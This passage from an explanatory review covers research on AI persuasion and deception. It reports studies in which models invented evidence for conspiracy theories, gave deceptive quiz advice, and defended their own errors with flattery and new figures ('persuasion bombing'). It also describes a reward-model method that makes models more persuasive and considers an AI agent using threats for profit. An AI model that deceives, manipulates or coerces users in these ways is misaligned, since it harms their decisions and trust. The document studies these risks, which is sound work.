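where E is the average message length that the researchers were aiming for, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. They set E at 51 words, close to the debaters' average. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

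| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect relative to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Any advantage the models have in reasoning, tact or knowledge was not enough to beat a well-prepared human at human speed. The trial restricted speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more.

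Some conditions of the contest favoured the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. They also had to persuade strangers in writing, whereas a doctor or friend already has the person's trust, and a canvasser may do better face to face. The result is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, which make up much of online persuasion, but it is little evidence about persuasion in a courtroom or on a doorstep.

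### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The *Levers* experiments varied the model's size, training, instructions and information about the user, so Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate how much each adds to its persuasiveness.

| Change | Average gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 points |
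| A reward model for persuasion, added to open models | 2.3 points |
| The same, added to commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by more than 3.2 points. The later version, from March 2025, was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Post-training is the most likely cause, though only the developers know what they changed.

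The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. It made no measurable difference. A reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's replies, worked better:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's ratings before and after.
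2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these records to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least twelve different replies to the person's latest message.
4. The reward model predicted the effect of each draft.
5. The system sent the draft with the highest prediction, and repeated the process at the next turn.

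Unlike reinforcement learning, this method doesn't change the persuading model. The gain comes entirely from choosing among its drafts, so it depends on how much the drafts differ. If the drafts' true effects followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of twelve would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. When the drafts are nearly alike, the standard deviation is small, and so is the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is why commercial models, which tend to give more consistent answers, benefited less.

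Suppose Maria's adviser worked this way, with success measured by sales of the risky fund. Maria writes that she is afraid of losing £100. The adviser drafts one reply that explains the odds and another that changes the subject to her friends' profits. The reward model then selects whichever approach has sold more of the fund to customers like her.

The method also works on small models. With a reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards in large commercial models therefore don't stop someone who can train a small one.

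Personalisation mattered much less than public debate about targeted advertising would suggest. In the *Levers* study, researchers added people's initial opinions and their reasons to the model's instructions, and in other tests trained models on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. Targeting can help only if people respond differently to the same message. Researchers have disputed whether they do, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). The *Levers* results suggest that these differences are small, at least for political arguments tailored using a short profile of the user.

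### The number of claims

The *Levers* experiments compared eight sets of instructions, and the most effective told the model to provide facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with good reputations among political campaigners, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (starting by drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the plain instruction.

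The models also made more claims when instructed to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction, compared with fewer than ten with the others. Across the eight sets of instructions, the persuasive effect was about 0.3 points larger for each additional claim. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs also suggest that factual claims make AI systems more persuasive.

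The expert contest supports this account. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the AI held to human speed made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The relationship also held among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

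Participants' ratings are also consistent with this. Restricting the AI lowered by about 12 points each their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points. They also found the restricted AI more human.

However, none of these experiments varied only the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone, its choice of arguments and how authoritative it sounds. In the *Levers* experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models. The remaining variation is large enough for other causes to matter. Each additional claim also seems to add less persuasive effect than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, cutting an AI from 37 claims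 to 12 should reduce its effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on which explanation is right. Someone who weighs each claim, or finds the one that answers her doubt, is responding to reasons, but someone who is impressed by the length of the list is making the mistake Maria would make if she took forty selected facts for a fair sample. At 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds, and the reader also has to write her own messages in that time.

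### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims that models made to people in the *Levers* experiments, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They had first confirmed on a sample that the system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Adding a reward model to open models lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which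 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, even though they can be invented to suit the argument. When the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. For a given total number of claims, a larger share of false ones did not increase persuasion either. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts on a narrow question probably runs out of reliable ones and starts to produce doubtful ones, although the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

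The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training open models on successful conversations made them about five points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the contest with human experts, accuracy varied widely among the AI models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

Readers do little to correct the errors. In the expert contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how much participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). False claims left people feeling just as well informed as true ones did. People can reject a bad reason only if they recognise it as bad, so it is hard to call this influence rational persuasion, even where the model seems to be sincerely offering evidence.

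The errors can also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to another press release from Nature Asia. The researchers had told the models on both sides to stick to facts. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, adds in AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Maria's one-sided adviser does.

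### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which came before the contest with experts, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that AI and human persuaders were about equal. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a range of uncertainty from −0.05 to 0.09. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the AI's lead would be half a point, or about two points at the top of the uncertainty range, compared with around six in the expert contest.

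For one thing, the models were older. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used versions of GPT-3, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

The format of the studies probably matters more than the age of the models. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single message and could not reply. An AI that writes one short text cannot use its speed, and the restricted AI's results in the expert contest show how much of the AI's lead depends on speed.

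Nearly half of the participants came from one project, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In its second experiment, the human-made message was a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, less than the AI in the expert contest wrote in an average message. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot did better than the video, which is what we would expect if the claim-density account is right.

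Hölbling and colleagues warn that their average hides large differences between studies. When they analysed several study features together, the AI had a greater advantage in conversations than in single messages. That analysis is fragile because it included only twelve comparisons, and its ranking of GPT-3 above GPT-4 is another reason for caution. But the later experiments support its finding about conversation.

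### From opinions to actions

People who change their minds may not act on their new opinions. To measure action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the AI models to get signatures without revealing that aim. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to these models raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

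The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations alone are weak evidence, since with only eight strategies, any correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. The results for individual strategies are stronger evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the strategies.

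One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did, and supporters need prompting more than arguments. Claim density may therefore explain how AI changes people's minds but not how it gets them to act, and a study that measures only opinions would miss a system that is good at mobilising people who already agree.

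The last of the four experiments in the expert contest tested whether persuasion led people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect is uncertain (1.5 to 11.6 pence).

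Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including emotion, commitment and practical planning. These ratings may reflect a general sense of being convinced, so we can't tell from them which tactic worked. A pound from a study bonus is also easy to give away, and neither experiment shows that an AI could persuade someone to make a large donation or change their vote.

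### How long the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o in the *Levers* experiments, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. In the expert contest, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

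A small part of the effect remained ten months later, when people who had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster. The AI's effect lasted at least as well, proportionally, as the human persuaders' did, though it should have faded faster if the AI had simply overwhelmed its readers.

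A 1.5-point lead over human persuaders after most of a year would matter in a close election if a campaign could reach enough voters repeatedly or shortly before they voted. Reaching them depends on people choosing to have persuasive conversations with AI without being paid. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on a universal basic income during ordinary use shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations.

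## What happens when an AI misleads people about facts or outcomes?

Careful reasoning gives little protection against deception, because someone who reasons well from a false number can still reach the wrong answer. In experiments, AI systems have been about as effective at misleading people as at informing them, at least within a single conversation. False claims about the outcome of a choice are especially hard to resist, because people can't look up the answer before they choose.

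### Lies, half-truths and mistakes

Maria's adviser could give her a false belief about the risky fund in several ways.

| Kind | What the adviser tells Maria |
|---|---|
| Lie | The chance of a gain is 40%, although the adviser has data showing 30% |
| Misleading true statement | The fund made money in both of the last two years, which were unusually good ones |
| Omission | The fund could gain £300, with no mention that it could lose £100 |
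| False promise | The company will refund any loss, although it has no intention of doing so |
| Honest error | The chance of a gain is 40%, a figure from a report that is out of date |

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) quotes a widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement made by someone who doesn't believe it and intends someone else to believe it. Researchers use the term paltering for misleading people with true statements. Omission is harder to classify because every adviser leaves something out, but it becomes deception when the adviser withholds a fact to maintain a false impression. A false promise misstates what the speaker intends to do. A company that means to refund Maria's loss but goes bankrupt first has broken its promise without deceiving her.

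Honest errors include hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce without any instruction to mislead. The wrong 40% figure does Maria the same outcome harm whether the adviser made an honest error or lied. Better data would correct an honest error, but it may not help if the adviser is lying to earn commissions, because the adviser may already have the right data.

It is often hard to tell which of these has happened, because researchers disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything. Jones and Bergen avoid the dispute by calling deception "strategic" when it depends on the system's instructions or rewards. Maria could not test this herself, but an investigator could run the adviser with and without an instruction to sell the risky fund. The falsehood is strategic if the adviser forecasts 40% only when instructed to sell the fund, while a mistake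 is more likely if it forecasts 40% both times.

### A small exaggeration that reverses a choice

Maria compares the funds by expected gain. If p is the chance of a gain that the adviser gives her, the risky fund appears to be worth:

p × £300 − (1 − p) × £100 = £400p − £100

The risky fund is worth more than the steady fund's £50 when 400p is greater than 150, or when p is above 37.5%. At the true figure of 30%, the risky fund is worth £20. If the adviser says 40%, it appears to be worth £60. An exaggeration of ten percentage points is enough to make Maria switch, which costs her £30 of expected gain.

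She can't detect the lie before she chooses, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the adviser lied about the fund's fees, she could look them up. But she can check a forecast in advance only against other forecasts or past results, and the adviser may be her only source for both.

Maria also learns little from the outcome. A loss would fit the adviser's forecast, which put the chance of a loss at 60%. The true chance was 70%, so a loss is only weak evidence that the forecast was false. If the fund gains, Maria will probably conclude that the adviser was right. An investigator would need about 140 independent results to have an 80% chance of rejecting the adviser's figure of a 40% chance of a gain by the usual statistical standard. Results from a thousand customers of the same fund would not be independent, because the customers all gain or lose together.

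Lying about the payoff would be riskier for the adviser. If the adviser gave the true 30% chance of a gain, it would have to claim a gain of more than £400 to make the risky fund look better, and a payout of £300 would expose the lie. A false promise of a refund would make the fund appear to be worth 0.3 × £300 = £90. Maria could easily discover that lie too, but only after she had invested, lost money and asked for it back.

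Maria can later see what the steady fund paid, but someone who turns down a job or a medical treatment because of a false forecast may never learn how it would have turned out.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments on deception need claims that researchers can check, so several have used disputed facts instead of forecasts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false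 and only 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. Neither experiment found a reliable difference between the size of the rise and the size of the fall. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

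These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group. That probably matters little, because in similar earlier studies, people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, which brought the participant's confidence down to 10%.

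Corrections also worked well on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended nearly six points below where it had started. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came straight after the deception, and participants first had to confirm they understood that they had probably seen false claims. The correcting model also had the whole transcript, including the first model's instructions. Outside an experiment, people misled by an AI get such help only if somebody notices the deception.

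Participants were unlikely to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments of the AI that promoted the theory as stronger than those of the AI that opposed it (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more among people the AI had misled. One reason may be that everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so an AI that opposed it was also disagreeing with them.

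### The effect of telling an AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments also raised belief by less, an average of 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against the theories remained about as persuasive as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

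Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory while presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of what it had been. If it had always promoted the theory, the effect would have fallen by about four points because its arguments were weaker. The other three points of the drop came from the conversations in which it did not promote the theory.

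Most of what remained seems to be paltering. GPT-4o could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context that showed they were innocent. Even without the accuracy instruction, most of its claims supporting the theories were true, and belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the ordinary model's conversations. A model barred from making false statements can therefore still use the method of Maria's one-sided adviser, and a fact-checker who reviews each claim may find nothing to correct.

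The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results for each version in the four experiments when it was told to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False share of its supporting claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
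| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so people believed it less afterwards. A capable model can evidently disregard an instruction to mislead people, but the results for Claude, Grok and Gemini show that developers were not reliably building models that did so.

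The models with the largest share of false claims were not the most persuasive. Gemini's share was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini persuaded people less. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones. The newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but this difference is harder to interpret because they wrote about twice as much per conversation and the participants were younger than in the first two experiments.

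### A quiz in which wrong answers cost money

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for accuracy in a quiz to give them a reason to be careful. The quiz had ten questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Some of the 888 quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, and the quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

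A second experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Persuader | Quiz takers working alone | With truthful persuasion | With deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

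Claude improved quiz takers' accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and reduced it nearly twice as much as they did when it argued for the wrong one. Because quiz takers' pay depended on their accuracy, honest advice raised their earnings and deceptive advice lowered them. Neither model's safeguards prevented it from misleading people at their expense.

Claude's honest advice roughly doubled people's odds of answering correctly, and its deception roughly halved them. People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, which is odds of about 2.4 to 1. Accuracy rose to 82.4% (about 4.7 to 1) with Claude's honest advice and fell to 55.1% (about 1.2 to 1) with its deception. Odds are a fairer comparison than the changes in accuracy, a gain of 12.2 percentage points and a loss of 15.1, because someone who already answers 70% of questions correctly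 has 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. DeepSeek's deception changed the odds more than its honest advice did, dividing them by about 2.2, while its honest advice multiplied them by about 1.7.

On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterwards they followed it less often (60.5% instead of 72.6%). This did not happen with human persuaders. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude when they knew enough to see that it was wrong.

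Claude's confident tone may explain some of its success. Its messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and contained more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Persuaders who used more of these words won more agreement. Liu and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative, because such words could accompany some other persuasive feature of the model's writing. If the tone does matter, it would make a false forecast more harmful. An adviser that tells Maria the risky fund will "definitely" gain is giving her a probability of 100%, when anything above 37.5% would have been enough to persuade her.

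### Asking the AI whether it is right

People who doubt an AI's answer often question the AI about it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a research paper by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, examines what happens next. In the study, 244 Boston Consulting Group staff used GPT-4 to analyse a business problem, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, a Harvard Business Review article. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches, focuses on 72 consultants who tried to check the model's work. They had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

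When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it, in three stages:

1. It added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion.
3. If they still objected, it combined claims about its credibility, further logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

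The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Nobody had told GPT-4 to mislead the consultants, so its original mistakes were probably honest errors. Its defence of them is more troubling, because an apology followed by fresh figures looks like the result of a second check. A consultant who believes GPT-4 has reconsidered the question has a false belief about how reliable the answer is. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, blames a design that favours adoption and "stickiness", which would make the behaviour a product of training.

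Downes (2026), a writer on learning technology, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. A student might also defend an analysis against a professor without manipulating anyone. The first objection is a good reason not to assume that current models behave the same way. The second is weaker, because even if the recommendation was defensible, the consultants needed to learn how strong the case for it was, and more advocacy would not tell them that. The study is also mainly evidence of propensity, since the researchers catalogued the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

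If Maria asked her adviser whether it was sure about the 40%, she would learn very little from a reply full of supporting figures, because the adviser could produce one whether its number was right or wrong. Walsh reports that the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Costello and colleagues set out the argument that AI persuasion should favor true claims. People can often tell strong arguments from weak ones, and true claims usually have more good evidence behind them. If AI makes arguments very easy to produce, the side with the better evidence should then be more persuasive. The opposing view is that a persuader who can invent evidence can make the strongest possible case for anything.

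On average, AI was about as persuasive when arguing for false conclusions as for true ones. GPT-4o moved belief in conspiracy theories about equally far in both directions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the odds of a correct answer by about the same factor whether it was honest or deceptive. The effects were similar only when the AI could make things up. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, its case against a conspiracy theory was more than twice as persuasive as its case for one. True conclusions seem to have better evidence available, but inventing evidence cancels this advantage because people rarely recognise false claims during a conversation.

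Arguing for the truth also worked better by some measures that don't show up in an average. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory made up the difference in the average through many small changes.

The gap was wider for what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After a model argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 8.8 points with any of the four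 models. People may be more careful about a claim that could embarrass them than about one they keep to themselves. Nobody published these posts, but the result suggests that false beliefs people get from an AI may spread less readily than corrections do.

This caution and the distrust that built up during the quiz do little for a person making a private decision. A quiz taker who happened to know an answer could catch Claude arguing for the wrong one and discount what it said afterwards. Maria has no independent knowledge of the fund's chances and will see only one result. If the fund happens to gain, she may well return to the same adviser with a larger sum.

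## When are rewards and threats from an AI unsafe?

Rewards and threats can change what people choose without misleading them. Maria's adviser could give her the true odds on both funds and still get her to buy the risky one by paying her to accept it or penalising her for refusing. Maria would know exactly how the adviser was influencing her. Whether the influence wrongs her depends on what she had before, what she gives up and who else it harms.

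### A payment and a threat compared

Maria expects £50 from the steady fund and £20 from the risky one, so any reward or penalty above £30 would reverse her choice. The investment company could openly offer her £40 to choose the risky fund. Or it could threaten to withdraw a budgeting service it already provides, which is worth £40 to her, unless she does.

| Proposal | Steady fund | Risky fund | Result for Maria |
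|---|---|---|---|
| None | £50 | £20 | Takes the steady fund and expects £50 |
| £40 payment for the risky fund | £50 | £60 | Switches and is £10 better off |
| Loss of the £40 service with the steady fund | £10 | £20 | Switches and is £30 worse off |

The odds are the same in every row. Even with the payment, Maria has a 70% chance of losing money, but she would lose £60 instead of £100. She is better off by her own standard, expected gain, but a more cautious person might not be.

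With either proposal, the risky fund ends up £10 ahead, so nobody could tell from that gap alone whether the company had paid Maria or threatened her.

The offer, however, costs the company £40 each time it works, so it makes sense only if the commission is larger than that. A threat that works costs nothing, because the company never has to carry it out. An AI agent instructed to maximise profit, with no other restrictions, would therefore do better with threats than with payments, provided that enough customers gave in and few took their business elsewhere.

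### What makes a proposal a threat

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped most later work on the subject. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the company coerces Maria only if all of the following are true:

- The company aims to keep her from choosing the steady fund.
- It communicates a claim to her.
- The claim indicates that if she chooses the steady fund, the company will do something that makes this choice less desirable to her than not making it.
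- She finds the claim credible.
- She does not choose the steady fund.
- Part of her reason is to make it less likely that the company will do what it said.

If Maria defied the company, Nozick would say it had at most attempted to coerce her. Some philosophers object that the company's conduct is the same whether or not she gives in, which may depend only on her mood that day. The objection is a good one when setting rules for an AI system, because developers must decide what the system may say before they know who will give in.

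Offers, like the travel salesman's, can have the same structure as threats. Philosophers usually distinguish them by comparing the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, which is how things would stand without the proposal. If Maria turns down the £40 payment, she still has the steady fund and her £50, so the payment is an offer. If she defies the threat, she loses a service she already had. The company could also combine the two by paying her £40 if she agrees and cutting off the service if she refuses. Philosophers call this a "throffer", and it counts as a threat because refusing leaves her worse off than before.

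Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him one day's beating if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to be treated.

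Maria's budgeting service raises the same problem. If her contract guarantees the service for a year, she both expects it and has a right to it, so a proposal to withdraw it is a threat on either baseline. If the service is a free trial that ends tonight, a proposal to extend it for buyers of the risky fund is an offer. The baselines conflict if the contract guarantees the service but the company routinely cuts it off for customers who choose the steady fund. Keeping it on for Maria would then be a favour compared with what the company usually does, even though the company owes it to her.

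Nozick proposed that when the baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the one without beatings. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter in such cases, they should decide every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, and a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay is not usually coercing them. Using what usually happens as the baseline also gives the wrong result in some ordinary commercial cases. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were, yet he is only making them a less attractive offer.

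Alan Wertheimer's baseline is what the person ought to have, so applying it often means asking whether the proposal would violate their rights. This is the best baseline for judging AI products, because if the baseline were what usually happens, a company could turn its threats into offers by treating its customers badly for long enough. Its drawback is that someone must first settle what people are owed. A contract may settle this for Maria, but what a company owes the users of a free chatbot is much less clear.

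Losing a £40 budgeting service is unpleasant, but Maria could reasonably accept the loss. The threat therefore fails the second part of Wertheimer's test, and the company has not coerced her. It has still threatened to take something that belongs to her, and she ends up £30 worse off if she gives in, so a rule that prohibited only coercion would permit many harmful threats.

Whether an offer is coercive can also depend on earlier wrongdoing. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined a destitute man on an island whose only potential employer offers him a job that pays barely enough to live on. Zimmerman called the offer coercive if the employer had stopped anyone from building boats to leave. One reply is that stopping the boats was coercive but offering the work was not. Either way, judging the offer requires knowing how the man lost his other options. If the company had blocked Maria from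 moving her savings elsewhere, for example, an investigator who read only the adviser's messages to her could miss it.

### Offers that harm someone else

Economists usually treat an incentive as a trade that both sides accept because both expect to gain. In *Ethics and Incentives* (2006), the political theorist Ruth Grant argues that this view leaves voluntariness as the only ethical standard. She illustrates the limits of that standard in the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, where she remarks that a mouse in a maze also has choices. Grant treats incentives as a form of power, alongside coercion and persuasion, and also judges them by their purpose and their effect on the character of the people involved.

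Bribery shows that a reward can be unsafe even when the person accepts it freely. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, describe a bribe as an incentive to act irresponsibly or against one's duties. Suppose Maria is investing on behalf of a local charity, and the company offers her £40 for herself if she puts the charity's money in the risky fund. She accepts freely and gains £40, while the charity's expected gain falls by £30. Telling Maria about the company's motives doesn't protect the charity, which bears the loss and doesn't know about the deal.

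Payments to advisers can do similar damage. In *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), an interview published by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Grant warns about incentives that lead people to neglect their professional responsibilities to clients, and says the mortgage industry misused incentives in this way. The £40 payment to Maria is less troubling than a commission on her purchase, because she knows about the payment and can weigh it against the risk, whereas a commission affects the advice before it reaches her.

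### Offers that are hard to refuse

Researchers who run medical trials have long disagreed about how much they may pay volunteers. They worry about "undue inducement", meaning an offer that influences people in the wrong way. *Payment for research participation* (Wertheimer and Miller, 2008) argues that an offer of payment is never coercive, although it can sometimes be an undue inducement. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, explains that payment isn't coercive because it adds an option, and people can still decline to take part.

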